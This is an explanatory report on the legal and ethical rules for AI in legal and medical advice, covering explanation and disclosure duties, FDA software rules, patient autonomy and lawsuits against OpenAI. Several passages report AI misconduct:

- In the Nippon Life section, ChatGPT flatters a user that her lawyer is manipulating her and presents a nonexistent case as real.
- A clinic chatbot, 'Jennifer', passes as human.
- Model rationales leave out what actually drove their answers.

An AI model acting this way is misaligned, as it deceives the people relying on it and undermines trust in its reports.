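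Courts can make the person responsible pay the opponent's costs. Elrod cites a case in which a man without a lawyer had to pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. But many penalties don't compensate the opponent. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had to pay $2,500 to the court, and so did the lawyer in *Leiske*, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

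Judges are often more lenient with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York judges were not imposing big fines on them for AI mistakes. That seems fair to people who can't afford a legal database, but it leaves their opponents, who may not have lawyers either, with the expense of dealing with the mistakes.

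In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts use software to screen documents at filing. This would spare opponents much of the work of checking citations, but false alarms could hurt honest litigants. The LePhantomCite test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a large free database, failed to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A tenant who correctly cited a real but obscure case might have to prove that it exists, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single search.

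Free access to judgments would help people check citations. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, and a tribunal there has said that people need only "a simple search on CanLII" to find out whether a case exists. A Canadian tenant could rule out an invented case in a minute or two. To find out whether a real case helps him, he would still have to read it and understand what the court decided.

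## What the law requires to be explained or disclosed

A tenant can check the law in a judgment by looking up every case it cites, but he won't learn whether a model helped the judge write it. Whether anyone has to tell him depends on where he lives and who made the decision. Some laws entitle people to an explanation of a decision about them, while other rules only require people to disclose that they used AI. A US rule gives software developers an incentive to show doctors the basis for a recommendation.

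### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor credit risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and CK asked for it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

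The Vienna court in CK's case saw clear signs that the company's information was false. In the terms used for models, the explanation was unfaithful, though it may have been plausible. An expert appointed by the court thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

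The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how much the company had to disclose. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, and the company can't refuse to explain this on the grounds that its system is complicated. If its real assessment differed from the score it sent her, it has to explain the difference.

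But the judges also ruled that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because both are too hard to follow. For a credit score like CK's, they suggested it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

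Suppose an office in Vienna uses a language model to score applications for legal aid from 0 to 100, and automatically refuses anyone who scores below 50. A tenant scores 42. The office changes only his monthly income, from €1,900 to €1,700, and the model gives a score of 55. The office can then tell him that he would have qualified with €200 less income a month. Since a model's score may vary even when the application stays the same, the office should run each version several times before telling him this.

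If the office instead asks the model to explain the score of 42, the model might write that his claim against the landlord is weak. That may be true, and even a good reason to refuse him. But he is entitled to know what produced the score, and the office can't establish that by asking the model.

### When a person makes the final decision

This GDPR right mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An obstetrician who reads a model's suggestion, examines the patient and forms her own view has used the model only as support. She still owes her patient the ordinary explanation of risks and alternatives, but the patient probably can't demand an account of the model's logic under the GDPR.

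It is less clear whether a decision is automated when the person in charge nearly always follows the system. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. So an organisation may still have the duty even if someone else acts on the score. If an official at the legal-aid office approved 200 of the model's refusals a day and changed one, the tenant would have a good argument that the model had made the decision.

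The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by covering some decisions in which a person plays a real part. Under its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), someone can ask for an explanation if an organisation made a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

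Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the list includes systems for employment, access to essential services, and the administration of justice. A diagnostic tool that counts as a medical device usually comes under Annex I instead, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask about it.

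The right has applied since 2 August 2026, but people may find it hard to use for some time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed three sections on high-risk systems but didn't change the date for Article 86. One of these sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which apply to Annex III only from 2 December 2027. The dates alone don't settle whether the tenant can use the right before then. An organisation could argue that its system isn't legally high-risk yet, and the tenant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists.

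The amended Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption for older systems may matter less for language models, which change often, than for a credit formula that stays the same for years.

Article 86 may not cover a judge's use of an ordinary chatbot even after these dates, because Annex III covers AI systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and the maker of a general chatbot may not have intended it for courts. The tenant whose judge relied on a faulty summary of the evidence would then depend on the judge's older duty to give reasons.

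### Reasons a doctor can review

US law gives developers an incentive to explain their software to doctors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which can mean that a developer needs its permission before selling the product. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided it meets four conditions:

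- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports professionals or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is meant to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

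Software that read a pregnant woman's notes and listed her birth options alongside the relevant guidelines might be exempt from regulation as a device. But the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives an example of a regulated device that analyses the baby's heart rate and other signals to decide when to perform a caesarean. It is not exempt, partly because it analyses signals and partly because it gives a specific instruction that a doctor may have to follow quickly.

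The guidance, dated 29 January, describes in detail what independent review requires. It isn't binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language what the product is for, which information it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. Doctors should be able to see whether the data came from patients like theirs and how well the product did in clinical studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing.

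In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has enough time to consider its advice, but she can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether its developers tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced its recommendation. The FDA treats the software as a device despite its large training set because she can't review the basis for its advice.

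Software for urgent decisions also fails the condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a proper review. The FDA adds that people are more prone to automation bias when they are in a hurry. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

### Whether a generated rationale would be enough

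Suppose a model recommends offering a woman a caesarean. It cites her diabetes, a scan estimating the baby's weight at 4.6 kg, and a guideline, which it links to, that recommends discussing a caesarean above 4.5 kg. Her obstetrician can check this justification against the notes and the guideline without knowing how the model works.

The statute refers to reviewing the basis for a recommendation, which might mean only the medical evidence for it. The FDA's examples partly support this reading. In one, software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient can qualify for the exemption. It identifies the studies behind its ranking, summarises how strong each one is, and points out those that best match the patient.

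Besides a good argument, the FDA expects the obstetrician to know how the developers tested the model and on which patients. The model could describe these tests, but the description would be useless unless somebody had done them. The developer of a general-purpose model would also struggle to describe suitable tests for every medical question a doctor might ask.

The mammogram example suggests that doctors should also be able to identify the factors that influenced a recommendation. A generated rationale is weak evidence of those factors, since models in the hint tests often left out what had changed their answers. If the woman's notes recorded that her sister was glad she had a caesarean, that might have influenced the model's recommendation even if its rationale cited only the baby's weight. A generated rationale could therefore meet part of the FDA's condition, but probably not all of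 it.

The exemption also lets qualifying software avoid the FDA's oversight as a device, so a doctor's ability to review the software takes the place of a regulator's scrutiny. That is a poor substitute if she can be persuaded by a citation that only seems to support the advice, as doctors who used CORA often were. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the software's advice. Such tests should include wrong recommendations that come with convincing reasons.

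The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a patient who asks a chatbot directly can't count on the rule's protection. Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software.

### Telling people that AI was involved

Rules on notice require much less. Since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU that provide chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). This rule doesn't require them to explain any particular answer.

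California has a more detailed law for healthcare. Under AGORA's text of *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to generate messages to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a human. This notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the beginning and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills need no notice. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the requirement as existing law in August.

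The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. This makes sense if the professional corrects the model's mistakes and takes responsibility for the message. But a tired doctor who skims forty drafts may count as having reviewed them, and her patients won't know that a model wrote the text.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review the records it creates and disclose its use to patients. Diagnostic purposes include recommending treatment based on a patient's medical record. The state can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing one. According to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, a second Texas law, House Bill 149, also requires healthcare providers to tell patients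 about their use of AI.

If an obstetrician asks a model to suggest a birth plan from a patient's record, then discusses the plan with the patient in person, Texas law would require the obstetrician to mention the model. California's AB 3030 probably wouldn't, because the obstetrician is speaking for herself rather than sending the patient a message that AI generated. Neither law requires the obstetrician to say how much the model influenced her.

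Lawyers have more discretion. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. A lawyer must disclose her use of it if a client asks. She must also consult the client when a model's output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as when she uses it to predict the outcome of litigation. She needs the client's informed consent before entering their information into a tool that may learn from it and reveal it to others, and a standard clause in her contract with the client isn't enough.

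A lawyer representing a tenant would usually not have to tell him that she used a model to fix the grammar in an email to the landlord. She should tell him if she used one to estimate that he had a 70% chance of winning and advised him to refuse a settlement offer on that basis.

English judges have to disclose even less. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says that judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, so they may use AI as a secondary tool without saying so. They are still personally responsible for everything they produce in their own name, and must read the underlying documents themselves and check any model output. The guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that a judge can't verify.

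There is a reasonable case for this. Judges have never had to list the books they consulted or the notes their assistants wrote, and the parties can already appeal against bad reasoning. A judge who follows the guidance and reads the landlord's letter won't be misled by a summary that omits it. But the tenant can't tell whether the judge followed the guidance. Colombia's Constitutional Court went further and required judges to make clear where and how they had used such tools.

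The English guidance also treats the parties and the judge differently. A judge who suspects that a person without a lawyer has used a chatbot may ask about it and find out what checks they made, but that person has no similar way to question the judge. This is partly justified, because judges have legal training and, according to the guidance, litigants rarely have the skills to verify a chatbot's answers. But it gives the tenant little help if the judge makes the mistake.

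### Does notice help?

The case for telling people that a model was used is strongest when knowing could change what they do. A patient who knows that a model suggested her treatment might ask whether the doctor checked it, mention something missing from her notes, or get a second opinion. If she later finds out that her doctor hid the model's role, she may stop trusting the doctor even if the advice was good. *Montgomery* concerned the risks of treatment, not the use of software, but a model's role in their care may also matter to many patients.

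One argument against requiring disclosure of AI use is that patients rarely hear which machine analysed their blood or which website their doctor looked at, yet their consent is still considered valid. Disclosure can also shift responsibility onto people who can do little with the information. For example, a clinic might tell a patient that AI wrote a message to her and then blame her for not questioning it.

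Telling people that AI was involved can also make them trust good advice less. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people the same medical advice, attributed to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought AI was involved, even if a doctor was too.

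Disclosure may have a small effect in ordinary correspondence. Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found that people were slightly less satisfied with replies when told that AI had written them, though more than three-quarters were satisfied either way.

Both studies measured people's attitudes in invented situations, so they don't show whether notice helps patients understand their options or catch mistakes. Lower trust is useful if the advice is bad and harmful if it is good, and a general notice doesn't help patients tell good advice from bad.

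Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 messages, 900 of them written by a model, and 2% of both the model's messages and the others contain a serious mistake. If the clinic labels the model's messages, a labelled message is no more likely to contain a mistake than an unlabelled one. Now suppose the clinic instead flags 50 messages that a second check found doubtful, and these include 10 of the 20 mistakes. One in five flagged messages contains a mistake, compared with one in 95 of the others, so the flag gives patients a much better reason to call the clinic than the label does.

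This fits the trial in which doctors did better when they saw a model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation. The doctors already knew the advice came from a model, so a notice that AI was involved would have given them no new information.

This suggests that labelling every message is less useful than telling people when a model has influenced an important decision and how the professional checked it. The American Bar Association's approach comes closest to this. A patient who asks about the model should still be told. The tenant doesn't need to know that his lawyer used a grammar checker, but if the 70% estimate came from a model, he should know that, and ask how often such estimates have been right, before he turns down the money.

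### What a model could say for itself

A model's own words could meet some of these duties, but not the ones that depend on what actually happened.

| Duty | What people must receive | Could a model's own words provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the logic of an automated decision (GDPR) | A process account | Only if tests confirm them |
| Explain an AI system's role in a decision (Article 86) | A process account of how the organisation used the system | No, because the organisation must describe what it did |
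| Explain the main elements of a decision (Article 86) | The justification that the decision-maker relied on | Only if the decision-maker really relied on those reasons |
| Let a doctor review a recommendation (FDA) | A justification, a reliability record and part of a process account | Only part of the justification |
| Explain risks and options to a patient or client | A justification | Yes, once the professional has checked them |
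| Disclose that AI was involved | A notice, which is none of the three | Yes for a chatbot, though a fixed label is more dependable |

A model is most useful for helping professionals meet their ordinary duty to explain. The obstetrician could ask it to describe shoulder dystocia in plain language, then correct any mistakes, add the risks of surgery, and go through the text with her patient. It wouldn't matter why the model chose those words. She would still have to find out what the patient cared about and make sure the patient understood.

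When a process account is needed, a model's explanation can at least suggest what to test. If the explanation from the legal-aid office's model is that the tenant's income was too high, the office can lower the income figure and see whether his score rises. If the score doesn't rise, the office should look for another explanation before it writes to him.

A model can also repeat published results about its own accuracy, but describing itself as accurate doesn't create a record of its reliability. Of the rules on AI in the table, only the FDA's condition calls for such a record, and that information goes to the doctor, so the pregnant woman may have to ask her obstetrician for it.

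## Should the public take advice directly from a model?

A pregnant woman can ask her obstetrician how reliable a model is, but many people turn to a chatbot because they have no professional to ask. The duties that doctors and lawyers owe don't cover what the chatbot tells them. Some ethicists and patient advocates welcome these tools in the name of autonomy, because a model can help people understand their situation and work out what they want. Others also appeal to autonomy, but think advice about a person's own case should come from someone who is licensed, loyal to that person and accountable for mistakes.

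### Support for a patient's own reasoning

People buying a house usually look at websites, ask relatives and pay a lawyer, rather than rely on one short conversation with an estate agent. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, contrast this with medical consent, which usually centres on a single conversation with a doctor. They build on Wilkinson and Levy's idea of scaffolded autonomy. On this account, people make their own decisions by relying on outside support, such as a friend's advice, a map or a calculator, and the support is part of what makes the decision autonomous. Allen and colleagues add that people who think of autonomy in more individual terms can still accept the practical benefits.

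One benefit is that patients could ask a model all the "trivial" questions they often keep to themselves for fear of wasting a doctor's time. A model can also help patients make vague values precise. The pregnant woman might say she wants an easy recovery, but that won't help her choose until she decides whether she means less pain, fewer nights in hospital, or being able to carry the baby up three flights of stairs.

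Allen and colleagues propose a process with four steps:

1. The doctor discusses the patient's goals and values with her and introduces the software.
2. The patient talks to a clinically validated model at home, for as long as she likes.
3. The model writes a report of her questions and worries, and of anything she seems not to have understood.
4. The doctor reads the report, talks through the gaps with her, and confirms her consent.

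An accountable professional therefore starts and finishes the process. This is very different from acting on a chatbot's answer alone, and many people who object to direct advice could accept this process.

In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) would also let patients choose how the model talks to them. A paternalistic model recommends a treatment, while an informative one gives only the facts. An interpretive model helps patients discover what they value, and a deliberative one may also try to persuade them that some values matter more than others. The researchers had GPT-4 write a conversation in each style about the same 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. The paternalistic doctor recommended removing the breast. The deliberative one settled on removing only the tumour, followed by radiation and hormone therapy.

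So a patient who thinks she is choosing only a tone of voice may also be choosing a treatment. The demonstration can't show how often this would happen, because GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's and could give her different wishes each time.

Allen and colleagues take several objections seriously. Patients may click through the conversation as they do with terms and conditions, or defer to the software because it seems objective. A text-only model can't detect visible signs of fear. The objection closest to their theory is that people sometimes form their values by making a choice, so having to rank longevity against comfort in a conversation with a model may fix a patient's priorities too early.

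If patients who use the model choose differently from those who don't, it would be hard to tell whether the model had steered them or simply helped them understand. Allen and colleagues suggest checking whether patients' choices fit the values they stated earlier, whether they stick to those choices, and whether they can explain them in their own terms. Suppose 60 of 100 women who use the model choose a caesarean, compared with 45 of 100 who don't. If 15 of the 60 change their minds within a week, against 3 of the 45, the model probably pushed some of the 60 towards a caesarean.

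These checks work best if the doctor records the patient's values before the patient talks to the model. Otherwise her choice might fit her stated values only because the model suggested both. But a patient who changes her values after careful thought would fail the same check, so a poor score would be a reason to talk to her rather than proof that something went wrong.

The proposal also needs testing. In *Augmenting research consent*, Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) discuss using language models to seek consent from people joining medical studies. They noted that nobody had yet built and trialled a model for this, but think one could supplement or replace the information sheet, the conversation with a researcher, or both. Ethics boards usually have to approve consent materials in advance, which they can't do with replies that a model writes on the spot. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues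 would keep researchers fully accountable for the consent process even if the model makes a mistake.

### People with nobody else to ask

The case for direct advice is strongest when the alternative is no advice. A lawyer at £200 an hour could use up the tenant's £1,200 deposit in six hours. Some people in KFF's poll said trouble affording or getting care was a major reason they had turned to chatbots.

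*Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hugo Campos used several models to help his elderly father, who had a severe, itchy rash and faced a wait of months for a dermatology appointment. Campos gave the models his father's clinical notes, blood results and photographs of the rash, and they suggested a link to his father's chronic kidney disease. Campos put together a plan of diet changes, cooler and less frequent showers, moisturiser and steroid cream, and used the models to translate it into Portuguese so that his father could help decide. The rash improved significantly within ten days.

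It might have improved anyway, and one success is weak evidence of how often such plans work. Campos is also an experienced patient advocate who compared the models' answers, searched online and emailed medical professionals. Campos and colleagues accept that many people lack the skills to do this, and that those who can pay for better models may get better answers.

The access argument also depends on what people would otherwise have done. The JUSTICE survey can't show whether chatbots keep people away from solicitors, but suppose they cut the share of people who consult one from 45% to 34%, roughly the gap the survey found. Suppose also that people make a sound decision 95% of the time with a solicitor and 50% of the time with no help. Without chatbots, about 70 in 100 people decide well (0.45 × 95 + 0.55 × 50). With chatbots, if the 66 who don't consult a solicitor all use one and decide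 well 80% of the time, the total rises to 85. If they decide well only 55% of the time, the total falls to 69, even though using the chatbot is better than having no help.

Whether the public should take advice directly from a model depends on how well people decide when they use one, which may be much worse than the model's test score suggests.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

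Unconscious patients can't ask for advice, and when one has left no instructions, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", a model that doctors and relatives could consult about what the patient would choose. It would be trained on the patient's own writings, such as emails and social media posts, and on earlier treatment decisions.

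The main objection is that a prediction isn't consent. A model might correctly predict that the pregnant woman will ask for a caesarean, but no surgeon could operate on that basis while she was awake and able to answer, because the prediction is only evidence of what she would say and doesn't give the surgeon permission. If people sometimes form their values by choosing, there may not even be a settled preference to predict. A man who wrote at 40 that he would rather die than use a wheelchair might find at 70, faced with the choice, that he wants to live.

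Defenders of the predictor can reply that a relative's guess isn't consent either, and that nobody can get consent from an unconscious patient. This seems right if the predictor only informs the people who have to decide. It would help if the model quoted the emails that support its prediction, because a daughter might recognise that her father was joking in one of them. She still couldn't be sure those emails had produced the prediction, and she should be able to overrule it.

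### A professional who has to answer for the advice

People who want to keep individual advice with professionals point out that both a lawyer's licence and her duty of loyalty protect her client. She can't represent both the tenant and his landlord in the deposit dispute, but the same model could advise both without either knowing. It might also flatter the tenant, or favour a company that pays its developer.

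What a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice is normally confidential. Brown (2026) reports in *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* that a federal judge in New York refused to let a criminal defendant keep AI-generated documents from prosecutors, even though the documents were meant to help his defence. A tenant who types "I did damage the carpet" into a chatbot may not realise that the landlord's lawyer could read it.

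Doctors owe their patients a duty of care, so a patient injured by careless treatment can sue. People who sue over a chatbot's advice may first have to prove that its maker owed them a similar duty. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case that a dead woman's parents brought in California in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that kept her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's claim that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

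Simulated empathy makes it harder to notice that a model has no duty to the person it advises. Campos and colleagues describe a patient who had exchanged friendly messages about prescriptions and an appointment with a clinic representative called Jennifer. When the patient arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. People often take warmth as a sign that someone is on their side. A warm doctor may have other interests too, but she has legal duties to her patient regardless of how she feels.

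In *Large language models for surgical informed consent*, Rudra, Balke and colleagues oppose "active" empathy, in which the model responds as if it cared, because it creates a false sense of connection. They accept "passive" empathy, in which the model recognises signs of a patient's fear or uncertainty and alerts the surgical team. This works well in a hospital, but somebody using a chatbot alone at home has no team to alert, and a model that recognised their fear but answered coldly might only make them feel worse.

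### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit in Illinois tests the argument for licensing, though the company suing was the opponent of the person who took the advice. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that the release she had signed made this impossible.

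Dela Torre uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that he was, and that his letter dismissed her perspective and was meant to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit."

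By then she had started a second lawsuit, and she later added Nippon Life to it. The insurer counts 44 motions, demands and similar filings in that suit, plus 14 requests for the court to accept certain facts as established. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that does not exist. When the insurer's side asked ChatGPT about the case, it responded as though the case were real and gave a summary.

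If these allegations are true, ChatGPT's reply about the lawyer's letter damaged Dela Torre's autonomy most. She needed to know whether the release prevented her from suing, which a second lawyer could have told her quickly. Instead, she received a judgment about her lawyer's motives, which led her to dismiss the one adviser who had told her the truth. But she had asked for that judgment, and a sympathetic friend might have given the same answer.

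Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence, and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process. Brown reports that Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is a tool with no legal knowledge, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI also called ChatGPT a research aid that improves access to justice. It said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that the judge in her case could deal with any bad arguments.

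Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI wants the benefit of two conflicting claims, that its model improves access to justice and that the model doesn't know any law. Both claims can be true, because a law book improves access to justice without knowing any law, but a law book can't read a lawyer's letter and tell his client what to think of it. Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, that the way OpenAI trained the model shows its intent, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors them. The case was still pending in October 2026.

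Kalish adds that Illinois law lets people represent themselves but would not let an unlicensed friend give the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave. A 1917 state law also bans corporations from practising law. Nippon Life relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals, although the 1917 law seems the obvious one to use against a company.

A win for Nippon Life would compensate the insurer for its legal bills but pay nothing to Dela Torre, who lost her lawyers and spent a year on hopeless motions. It might also lead companies to stop their models from helping people with good claims. To protect the people who take the advice, the law would have to give them a claim of their own.

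### Laws that restrict the advice

New York State Senate's *S7263* (2025) would make companies liable for damage caused by a chatbot "impersonating certain licensed professionals." The law firm Dechert quotes the bill as banning "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already stop unlicensed people from giving, so a chatbot could break the rule without claiming to be a lawyer. Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful.

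According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a company could not avoid liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human. The bill covers whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology. If a hospital built its own chatbot on a licensed model, the hospital would therefore be liable for the chatbot's advice instead of the model's developer.

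The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. New York did act on chatbots in October, but to address a different problem. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes restrictions on companion chatbots to protect children.

Other states have passed narrower laws. California bans AI systems from implying that they are licensed health professionals, but the ban does not restrict the advice itself. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy since August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling.

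The effect of New York's bill would depend on how courts distinguished general information from advice on someone's own case. A chatbot could probably still tell the tenant how long landlords have to return a deposit, since a leaflet can do that. It probably couldn't tell him that his landlord had missed the deadline and that he should refuse the offer, which is the part he most needs help with. The ban would protect him from bad advice, but he may not be able to afford a lawyer, and then he would have no advice on his case.

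Licensing laws have served more than one purpose. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said the state's law protected people from the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders." But Kalish notes that lawyers later faced powerful competition from corporations that did legal work, and the 1917 ban removed some of that competition. A rule that keeps chatbots out of law would likewise protect lawyers' fees as well as their clients. The rule could still be a good one, but its defenders need evidence that people do worse with a chatbot than with whatever else they can get.

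### What people did with three models' medical advice

The best evidence in medicine comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

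The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants decided what to do in one or two scenarios and named the conditions they had in mind.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the model users named one, this ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did.

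Using a model did not significantly change where people decided to seek care. About 43% of all participants chose the right option, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases, so even a person who always copied the model's choice would often have been wrong.

Information went missing in two places. The first was on the way into the model.

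| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked about the missing details. The tenant similarly left out the landlord's email about the boiler because he didn't know it mattered.

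More information was lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included one. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

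The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number.

This is strong evidence that a model's knowledge doesn't automatically reach the person who asks. It is weaker evidence about people who are really ill, because the participants were paid £2.25 to act out a script. They may have tried less hard than someone in pain, though they were also calmer. The control group could search the internet, so the trial doesn't show that a model is worse than no information, but the internet is the realistic alternative for most people in Britain.

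Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. A current model would probably choose the right level of care more often and might ask better questions. But better test scores alone may not help much. The three models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with them, and neither did conversations in which another model played the patient. Even doctors using GPT-5.4 in the NOHARM experiment often left out its good suggestions, so a newer model doesn't necessarily close the second gap.

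The results count most heavily against using a general chatbot as the first source of advice on a new symptom. They count less against the consent process that Allen, Levy and Wilkinson propose, in which a doctor has already made the diagnosis and checks afterwards what the patient understood. The pregnant woman knows she has diabetes and what her two options are. She mainly needs to understand the risks and decide which matter most to her, and the Oxford trial didn't test that.

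### What happens when people take legal advice

Evidence on legal advice from models mostly shows that people use it, not whether it helps them. Brown describes a study by two doctoral students of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases. The share brought by non-prisoners without a lawyer rose from an average of 11% to nearly 17% in 2025. The volume of court filings was also 158% higher than before AI. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

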